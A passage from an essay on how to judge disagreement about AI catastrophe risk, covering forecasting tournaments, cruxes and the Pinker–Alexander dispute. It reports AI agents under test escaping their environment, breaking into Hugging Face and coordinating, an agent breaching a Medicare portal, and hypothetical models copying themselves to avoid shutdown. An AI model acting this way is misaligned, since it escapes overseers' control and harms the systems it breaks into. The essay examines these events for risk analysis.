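Nearly all the settled predictions concern what AI systems can do. The dispute over catastrophe is also about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

Suppose Frank, an invented skeptic, is 80 percent sure that AI progress will soon stall and 20 percent sure it will continue. He thinks the next model would have a 30 percent chance of passing some difficult test if progress is stalling, and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. The model passes. Frank should now think it 43 percent likely that progress will continue. If the following model passes an equally difficult test, he should raise this to 69 percent. Both results count against his original view, and if he is reasonable, he has changed his mind about AI's abilities.

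Frank's estimate of the risk also depends on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is if progress continues. He puts that chance at 1 percent, and at zero otherwise, so his estimate of the risk rises from 0.2 to about 0.7 percent. Grace began with the same doubts about progress and corrected them by the same amount, but she thinks continued progress would bring a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Her estimate rises from 10 to about 35 percent.

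| | Frank | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress continues, before the tests | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that progress continues, after the tests | 69% | 69% |
| Chance of catastrophe if progress continues | 1% | 50% |
| Estimate of the risk, before the tests | 0.2% | 10% |
| Estimate of the risk, after the tests | 0.7% | 35% |

Grace and Frank both underestimated AI, and both should be more than three times as worried as before. But Grace's final estimate is still fifty times Frank's, and the tests did not narrow the gap. Frank still has no reason to take a precaution with an action threshold of 2 percent, like the one Ann declined.

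Real people divide in the same way. Mounk writes in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Kaplan therefore doesn't underrate what AI can do, yet he thinks it is about as likely to cause human extinction as aliens are to land tomorrow. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants in its 2022 tournament and found no clear link between how accurately they predicted near-term events and how likely they thought human extinction was.

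But a skeptic can't dismiss every mistake about capabilities as irrelevant. If someone was calm only because they thought AI would never be clever enough to be dangerous, progress has weakened that reason. Anyone judging Pinker therefore has to ask how much of his case depended on the predictions that failed.

His argument about dominance hardly depended on them, because a system that can add trophies may have no more desire for power than one that can't. His argument that intelligence is not a single quantity depended on them more. It suggested that AI might stay bad at some things while becoming good at others, but Alexander cites evidence that AI systems tend to improve at many things together. In a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Alexander grants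 that AI is still better at some tasks than at others, but expects continued progress to bring even its weakest skills above human level.

To show what he thinks is wrong with Pinker's argument, Alexander recalls a 2017 joke paper about whether machines could ever be larger than people. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" objects that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The joke counters the claim that comparing the intelligence of people and machines makes no sense, but it doesn't address what the machine would want. Also, a single factor behind test scores covers only the skills that somebody has tested.

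### Whether views move when predictions fail

Everyone who makes predictions gets some wrong, so what a person does next is often more informative than the mistake.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political events, such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, and went back to them afterward. Many whose predictions had failed were about as confident in their theories as before. They said that the predicted event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Experts whose predictions had come true seldom wondered whether they had just been lucky.

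Any of these excuses may be correct. A forecaster who said in advance that her date was uncertain by several years can fairly say she only got the timing wrong. But if she thinks of the excuse afterward and can reuse it every year, no evidence can count against her belief. A skeptic who has been saying since 2019 that AI is about to stop improving is doing the same thing as a prophet who keeps moving back the date of the end of the world.

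IT之家 reports that Pinker admitted in a letter to an opponent that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. This admission counts against the charge of complacency, because Kawall's complacent person is satisfied with how well he is doing and doesn't look for his own errors.

Both of Pinker's mistakes made AI look safer than it was, so a reader can reasonably ask whether correcting them changed his view of the danger. It seems to have changed in part. He counts unconstrained agents and cyberattacks among the dangers he takes seriously, but he still considers most doom scenarios preposterous. This is consistent if the scenarios fail because intelligence and the desire to dominate are different things, since neither admission affects that argument. Recklessness does weaken the hope that companies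 will take precautions voluntarily, and Pinker seems to accept this, because he asks for independent oversight.

"AI 2027" does well on this question. By the end of 2025 its authors had moved their forecast for the full automation of programming later, and in spring 2026, after new results, they moved it earlier again. Someone who wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to make the first change. But both changes were to dates. A reader should also ask whether the authors think catastrophe is less likely when AI develops more slowly, just as she asks Pinker whether his admissions changed his view of the danger.

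Bregman treats the AI skeptics' retreat from one claim to the next as a sign of denial. But people should give up a claim when the facts refute it. The retreat looks bad if the same person held each position in turn and was equally sure of the conclusion every time, because then their confidence never depended on the reasons they gave. If different skeptics held the different positions, Bregman has described a group in which perhaps no one changed their mind.

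When a person's views don't change after a failed prediction, either the prediction had little to do with their real reasons or they are ignoring evidence. One can find out which by asking what the reasons are and whether the person gave them before the prediction failed. Even someone who plainly ignores evidence may be right about the danger by luck.

### One standard of proof for both sides

People are usually quicker to find faults in a claim they dislike. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so the same method supported deterrence for some and counted against it for others. The students tended to find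 the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups said they were further apart than before.

The researchers swapped which method supported which conclusion, so we can see that the students were biased without knowing whether executions deter murder. Anyone can try the same test on an argument about AI by keeping its form and reversing its conclusion.

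Steven Pinker has accused people who worry about AI risk of having low standards. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says they begin with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", and that their discussions ignore evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. A reader who is undecided about the risk can check this complaint about their reasoning by writing out the steps. The concern is fair, because a long argument can be weak even if each step looks strong. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all five hold is only about a third.

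The same standard applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose a skeptic says that careful engineering will keep AI under control. That requires companies to do the engineering, their tests to reveal the problems, engineers to fix those problems, and rival companies to do the same. If each of these is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 41 percent. Pinker recommends such engineering, which is different from predicting that it will happen. But anyone who treats it as a reason not to worry is also relying on a series of assumptions, and Pinker's own remark about reckless companies casts doubt on the first.

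People concerned about AI risk can reply that their argument isn't a single chain, because a catastrophe could happen in several ways and only one has to occur. They can also deny that the steps are independent, since a company that skips one precaution is more likely to skip the next. These are good replies if those who make them also accept similar replies from skeptics, who may say that there are several ways to prevent a catastrophe and only one has to work.

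Alexander says that since each GPT model has been better than the last, people should expect this to continue, and that nobody has a compelling argument for why progress would stop at any particular point. A skeptic could use the same reasoning to say that since no GPT model so far has caused a catastrophe, people should expect the next one not to either, and that nobody has a compelling argument for why safety would end at any particular point. Alexander would surely reject this, but to be consistent he needs a reason to extend one trend and not the other.

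He can answer that researchers know roughly what makes the models better. It is more computing power and more data, and companies are adding both. The record of safety comes from models that were too weak to kill everybody, so it tells us little about models that might be strong enough. That is a sensible answer, but it depends on an argument about AI and not on the trend alone.

Both men also complain about personal attacks, though each seems to engage in them a little himself. Pinker insists on the difference between an idea and a person, but in the 2023 passage he says that people concerned about AI risk share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with other communities he thinks have gone astray. Membership in a community has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. Alexander objects to personal attacks in the same letter in which he promises to impugn Pinker's honor.

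Someone who uses a double standard is more confident than their evidence allows. But finding a double standard doesn't show which standard is wrong. A skeptic who demands strict proof of danger but accepts loose proof of safety may be too strict about danger, too lax about safety, or both.

### Whether anything would change the person's mind

A person who can name an observation that would change their mind is open to evidence. Naming it is most useful if they write it down before anyone knows what will happen, since they could easily decide later that a different result was the one that mattered.

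Pinker says he shares Alexander's liking for bets, and asks, "shouldn't these be over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion?" That is a good sign, but being willing to bet doesn't commit him to anything until he names a prediction, such as a task that AI agents will not manage by a certain date.

The concerned find it especially hard to name evidence that would prove them wrong. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and has given no date. Without a date, humanity's survival through any given year can't refute the prediction, and if it comes true, nobody will be left to collect on a bet. The concerned could still say what earlier evidence would lower their estimate, such as a particular result in alignment research or a certain number of years of capable agents behaving well.

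Kaplan's comparison with aliens raises the same problem for skeptics. He told Mounk that he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI, and that people don't worry about aliens because the probability "appears to be fairly low". It would appear higher if astronomers reported an alien ship. Kaplan would have a good answer to this problem if he could describe a comparable AI event, short of a catastrophe, that would make him worry.

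When someone can't say what would change their mind, it may be that nothing would. They may also never have thought about it, which is common and easy to fix, or the belief may be so well supported that it is hard to imagine giving it up. For example, few people can say what would persuade them that two and two make five, and this doesn't show that they are complacent.

### How each side read the break-in at Hugging Face

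In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Each side has since cited the event as support for its existing view, which can look like a failure to learn from it.

Zvi, a blogger concerned about AI risk, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the hack "should update your perspective" on whether to slow AI development. He added that people could still reasonably disagree about how soon to act. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the hack as one of two reasons he had become more worried. The other was that AI may soon improve itself without human help.

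Mounk, who does not campaign on the subject, put the case for alarm to Kaplan. The agents left an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, looked online for help with their test, and coordinated with one another while doing so. Kaplan replied that people should keep such incidents separate from the question of extinction, which he regards as a made-up risk made famous by films. The cybersecurity practitioners who blamed skipped precautions made a similar distinction. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, took the same approach to a later incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He thinks it shows that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

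The concerned focus mainly on the agents' attempt to get out, and the practitioners on the fact that OpenAI let them. The incident required both, so someone could accept both readings and think that companies need better security now and better-behaved agents before long.

Whether anyone failed to update depends on what they expected before July. Suppose a worried researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and was already 80 percent sure that agents would escape from a test that year. Out of 100 possible futures, she expected an escape in 80 and a catastrophe in 10. Even if all 10 catastrophes were among the 80 escapes, an escape could raise her estimate only to 10 in 80, or 12.5 percent. So a person who claims to have confidently expected the break-in can't also claim to have learned a great deal from it. Amodei's increased worry makes sense if the attack surprised him.

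The calculation may come out very differently for a skeptic. If he put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the chance of an escape at only 10 percent, news of an escape could reasonably raise his estimate of catastrophe to as much as 10 percent. How far it should rise depends on how closely he thinks escapes and catastrophes are connected. If he says that nothing has changed, he owes an explanation. A skeptic who had long complained that AI companies neglected basic security, and who had expected something like this, has more reason to leave his estimate unchanged.

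So neither reading is in itself a failure to update. To show that a particular skeptic failed to update, a critic would need something he wrote before July in which he said or implied that agents would not behave like this. Showing that a particular concerned person overreacted would take evidence that she already expected something as bad as the break-in, or that she would have been just as alarmed if the agents had stayed where they were. A well-behaved AI may be hiding its intentions, as some people argue, but someone who counts bad behavior as proof of danger and good behavior as proof of concealment has stopped learning from behavior.

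Later events could favor one reading over the other. If agents keep escaping environments that independent security experts consider well built, skipped precautions will become a less plausible explanation. If the incidents stop once companies take ordinary precautions, the practitioners will look right about the cause, though not necessarily about what more capable systems would do.

### Why the accuser's certainty counts for little

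People who call their opponents complacent or panicked usually feel sure of it. The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied where that feeling comes from.

In 2002 Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the habit of taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how prone they were to each bias, and how prone the average American was, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves about 5.3 on average, and the average American about 6.8. Stanford students might be less biased than other people, so the researchers also had students compare themselves with their classmates. Again they tended to rate themselves as less biased, which can't be true of everyone in a class.

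In a second study, 91 students rated themselves against other students on qualities such as consideration for others. The researchers then told them that people tend to rate themselves too highly on such questions, and asked whether this tendency had affected their answers. Knowing about the bias did little to help the students find it in themselves. Only 24 percent thought they had rated themselves too highly, while 63 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

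Pronin's explanation is that people use different evidence to judge their own bias and other people's. To judge their own, they look inward, find no wish to be unfair, and conclude that they are being objective. They can't look inside anyone else, so they judge other people by what they do and say. But most biases work without any conscious intention, so looking inward wouldn't reveal a bias even if it were there.

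Disagreement makes this worse. In experiments that Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin published in 2008, people saw those who disagreed with them as biased. People who were led to see an opponent as biased chose more aggressive ways of dealing with him. Others then saw those aggressive people as more biased and less worth cooperating with. Kennedy and Pronin call this a spiral, and a quarrel that moves quickly from "preposterous" to "dishonorable" at least resembles one.

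Accusations of bias can still be true, and opponents are sometimes the first to notice a real bias. But if people tend to see bias in anyone who disagrees with them, an accuser would probably be as sure of bias in a careful opponent as in a careless one. So Eve, who is still undecided, can learn very little about the opponent from the accuser's certainty, or from her own once she has picked a side.

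A reader can partly guard against her own bias by keeping names out of the comparison. To find out whether Pinker or Alexander has the better record, she can ask a friend who has not followed their dispute to score their old predictions without knowing who made which. To check whether she holds both sides to the same standard of proof, she can write down what she would accept as good evidence before she finds out which side it helps.

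## Stating the disagreement as forecasts and points of dispute

One way to describe the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander is to report what each expects, as a probability with a date, and then look for the questions that divide them. Calling Pinker complacent or Alexander panicked takes a side instead of describing the disagreement. A blind comparison of old predictions can show which of them has the better record, but not what they disagree about now.

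A forecast doesn't imply any judgment of the person who makes it. Everyone can accept that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, whether they find that number alarming or absurd. The questions that divide them are the points of dispute, which forecasters call cruxes. Learning the answer to a crux would change how much two people disagree.

### An invented point of dispute

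Helen puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century at 20 percent, and Ivan puts it at 1 percent. They agree that it would be a warning sign if, within the next five years, an independent laboratory found that an AI system had copied itself to another company's computers to avoid being switched off. Helen thinks there is a one in three chance of this happening. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30 percent if it did and lower it to 15 percent if it didn't. Ivan thinks there is a one in ten chance, and would raise his estimate to 6 percent if it happened and lower it to about 0.4 percent if it didn't.

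They can't choose these numbers freely, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. One-third of 30 plus two-thirds of 15 is 20, so Helen's numbers are consistent. If she said that the sign would raise her estimate but its absence would leave it at 20, she would contradict herself, because her expected later estimate would be above 20 and her current one should be too.

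| | Now | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen's estimate | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Ivan's estimate | 1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 24 | 14.6 |
| Helen's estimate divided by Ivan's | 20 | 5 | 34 |

If the sign appears, both become more worried. The gap between their estimates grows from 19 to 24 points, but the ratio of Helen's estimate to Ivan's falls from 20 to 5. If the sign doesn't appear, the gap shrinks but the ratio rises to 34. In either case, whether the evidence has moved them closer together or further apart depends on whether the disagreement is measured in points or as a ratio.

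The gap in points shows how far Helen and Ivan differ about the average loss from doing nothing. The ratio shows that Ivan has changed his mind a great deal, since his estimate is six times what it was before. But anyone choosing a precaution mainly needs to know whether both estimates are on the same side of its action threshold. If the threshold is 2 percent, Helen favors the precaution today and Ivan opposes it. Once the sign appeared, both would favor it, even though the gap in points had grown. If the threshold is 10 percent, they would still disagree.

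Helen and Ivan both expect the gap between their estimates to shrink on average, in percentage points, because each expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. Helen expects her own estimate to average 20 percent and Ivan's to rise to an average of about 2.3 percent. Ivan expects his own to average 1 percent and Helen's to fall to an average of 16.5 percent. The average gap would stay at 19 points if they agreed on how likely the sign is.

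Writing the numbers down also makes a later accusation easier to check. Suppose the laboratory reports the sign and Ivan stays at 1 percent. Helen can point to the 6 percent he wrote down and ask what has changed. If he has no answer, she has evidence that he failed to update, even if she doesn't know the true risk. Ivan can ask Helen the same thing if five years pass without the sign and she is still at 20 percent.

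### The 2022 tournament

The tournament whose participants underestimated AI's progress in mathematics also asked them about human extinction. It ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (outstanding forecasters). They discussed their forecasts in several stages, with incentives to be accurate and to share persuasive arguments.

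Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarize the outcome in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

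Readers of the results, published in 2023, suspected that one group or the other had not studied the question enough. Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview. These suspicions resemble the charges of complacency and panic, but the institute could test them because they concern what people had read and whom they had talked to.

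### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the earlier tournament who had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

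The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, along with other material on the risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for points of dispute. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

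The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| | Start of the project | End of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.1% | 0.12% |
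| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 points to about 20, but not all of that change came from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one of the six cited a new understanding of the evidence, which concerned how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived. At the end, the median estimate among the concerned was still more than 150 times the median among the skeptics.

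Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain this. In a survey afterward, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael, said that skeptics think many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned think many things would have to go right for it to survive. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and it may be possible to summarize a view well without fully understanding it.

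The result counts against one common form of the complacency charge. PauseAI says most people instantly dismiss the idea of extinction from AI, but these skeptics studied it for two working weeks and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The result counts equally against the idea that the concerned would calm down if they spent time with thoughtful skeptics. But the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly and explained themselves well, so the experiment doesn't show how the average skeptic or the average concerned person reasons, and the medians of 20 and 0.12 percent don't show what experts in general believed.

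### The questions that divided them

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible points of dispute, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. The participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the risk if it happened. The researchers calculated how much the answer should change each person's estimate of the risk on average, and how much closer it should bring any two people's estimates. They measured this on a logarithmic scale, because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often means more than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

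The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave this outcome a 25 percent chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1 percent. The question was the best point of dispute for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

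The researchers ranked the pairs by how much this question would help, and Yael and a skeptic called Blake were the middle pair. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 percent. She would move to 30.5 percent if the evaluators found these abilities and to 19.4 percent if they didn't. Blake was at 0.2 percent and would barely move either way. As with Helen and Ivan, the gap in percentage points would grow if the evaluators found the abilities and shrink if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should reduce this pair's disagreement by about 5 percent on average.

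Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned being reassured as years pass without the sign. If the sign appeared, the skeptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they thought it very unlikely to appear. The agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face got out of their test environment, but that doesn't settle the question by itself. Evaluators would still have to conclude that models could do all three things in the wild.

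The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, if AI systems wrote successful apps and articles for respected journals, or if the government required companies to test models before release. Yet people who argue about AI in public often expect economic and technical news to settle the matter. The participants were making ten-minute forecasts, and some of the questions may have been badly worded. Still, their answers suggest that a critic who faults a skeptic for ignoring AI's economic success may be pointing to something the concerned also consider irrelevant.

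The two groups were waiting for different evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 2 percent, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics cared more about whether anyone was developing technology that could kill everybody, and whether an AI system had swung an election on its own. They were reluctant to rely on theory and wanted to see dangerous behavior in practice.

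Each group also trusted its own experts most. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer to the second question would, on average, push the groups further apart, because most skeptics said they would ignore it. Participants could be showing loyalty to their own side, but they might also reason that if people they trust have changed their minds, those people must have learned something important.

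Sometimes people agreed about an event but disagreed about what it would mean. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The skeptics were split on this, and so was the other group, so whether someone is a skeptic would not predict their reaction.

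No single question explained much of the gap. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because a one-in-ten chance would already account for the whole 0.1 percent. There are also seventy years between 2030 and 2100, and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. The groups started from different assumptions too. Skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, while the concerned pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

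### Agreement over a longer period

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about the next thousand years and about a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI.

| When the first such harm happens | Concerned, median | Skeptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
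| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns needn't add up to 100. The concerned group thought that if AI did great harm, it would probably do so this century, while the skeptics saw the risk as spread over ten centuries. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

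A critic who calls these skeptics complacent would therefore have to argue mainly about timing. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 can reasonably think that people will have better tools by then and that many precautions can wait. The critic would have to explain why the danger will come sooner or why early precautions are worth taking anyway. The two groups gave similar totals but disagreed about extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02 percent. Forecasts for the year 3023 also deserve little trust, as many participants said.

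Several skeptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. Both estimates were well above his threshold for the precautions he had in mind. A reporter who knew only his probability would have been wrong about which side he took on policy.

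### Sorting the reasons people give in public

The collaboration took months and involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to look for points of dispute in a much larger body of conversation, the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. For each guest, the models extracted every conclusion about AI's risks and effects, along with the reasons for it. They then sorted the reasons into five kinds: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

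They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones on existential risk. They compared nearly every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, even when the speakers had never met, and 82 percent of the pairs had contradictory conclusions. They then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the others were resolved.

About 40 percent of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about what will happen, and 11 percent were about values. Only 19 percent were about present facts, although such facts made up almost 39 percent of the reasons people gave. Disagreements about values were more common when guests discussed whether AI companions damage human relationships, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

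LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared on different episodes, illustrate the result. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks no one can guarantee permanent control of a system that rewrites itself, and that humanity gets no second chance after a fatal mistake. A neutral reporter could say they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, and whether every serious failure will leave someone able to correct it.

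The method has weaknesses. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of either side, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated reason that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, which supports the extraction but not necessarily the later step of deciding where two arguments diverge. Koçak and colleagues also stress that they studied what people said, which may differ from why they believed it. This means that a guest in denial could still give respectable forecasts.

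Even so, neither the study nor the adversarial collaboration found that the dispute is mainly about whether extinction would be bad, although the two used very different methods. That is a reason to doubt anyone who says that skeptics don't care about humanity's survival. Values may matter more in deciding what to do, because people who agree about the risk can still disagree about how much progress to give up to reduce it.

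### What AI 2027 and its critics agree on

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" give competing accounts of AI's future. In July 2025, two of their authors attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Together with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Carlini and five authors from the two sides set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

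Much of the agreement between the two sides depends on the concept of "strong AGI", their term for AI systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until such systems existed, spreading fairly gradually and working mostly as a tool. They also agreed that the result would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Their disagreement is more about whether strong AGI will arrive soon than about what it would mean.

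Both sides thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris. Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, though the "AI 2027" team agreed "only barely". That team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

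The two sides also agreed on several precautions:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors examine their systems.
- Governments need their own technical experts and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Everyone should treat AI systems as possibly misaligned, because alignment remains unsolved.

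Someone who read only "AI as Normal Technology" might call its authors complacent for doubting that superintelligence is near. This list makes that charge harder to support, at least if "complacent" means wanting to do nothing.

The two sides still disagree about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. "AI 2027" predicts that each generation would build a better one, with rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other outside obstacles to hold progress back. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest, "paradigmatic" disagreement with its critics, and expects this cycle of improvement to begin within two to ten years. The two sides also have an older, unresolved dispute about whether AI can be controlled without solving alignment, though both agree that other methods help with weaker systems.

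Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself in this way. That is a good answer to what would change their minds. But Asterisk printed no probabilities of catastrophe, so a reader can't tell how far either side would move. In an earlier guide, AI as Normal Technology explained why a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find. For example, a compromise date for strong AGI would misrepresent people who don't think a laboratory can build it without long experience in the real world.

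The failed search for near-term disagreements suggests that the two sides expect the same events over the next few years. If so, those events can't show which side is right, and neither side fails to update by keeping its view. Both sides can also be wrong about what will happen. In the 2022 tournament, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster both expected AI to win a gold medal in mathematics at least five years later than it did.

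### Comparing estimates from different years

The estimates that drew attention in 2026 mostly came from individuals, and they are hard to compare with older estimates because the questions were different.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, median | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
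| Concerned group, median | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptic group, median | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Alexander, as Pinker reports | 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | 20% to 33% |

The table doesn't show whether the concerned have become calmer or more frightened since 2023. Hubinger's deadline is decades earlier than the others, so his estimate for 2100 must be at least as high as his ten-year estimate and could be much higher. Finding out whether opinion has shifted would require asking the same people the same question again, or asking it of a new group chosen in the same way.

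Forecasts also depend on the wording of the event. In 2023 the researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, about eight times the group's final estimate for an existential catastrophe. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill the last survivors in remote places. Quoting only the estimate for existential catastrophe would make them seem less worried about mass death than they were.

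### What forecasts leave undecided

An accurate record of each side's forecasts doesn't show who is right. If the concerned say 20 percent and the skeptics 0.12 percent, the truth could be near either figure or far from both, and there is no special reason to favor the midpoint. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. The experts know more about AI, but people who already feared it may have been more likely to become experts in its dangers.

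Some people object to giving such numbers at all. For example, CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single probability may not be the best way to express it.

Forecasts are also weak evidence of how someone reached them. A careless forecaster's numbers can add up just as Helen's do. His forecasts become useful evidence about his reasoning only after the events in question have happened, or failed to happen, and he has had to respond.

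Many people in the dispute never give a probability. A newspaper reader who thinks the alarm is overblown may mean that the risk is one in a million, or that it is one in fifty but a proposed treaty is a bad idea. A reporter should ask him which he means or, if she can't, describe his view in words rather than invent a probability for him.

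## Choosing words that do not decide the question

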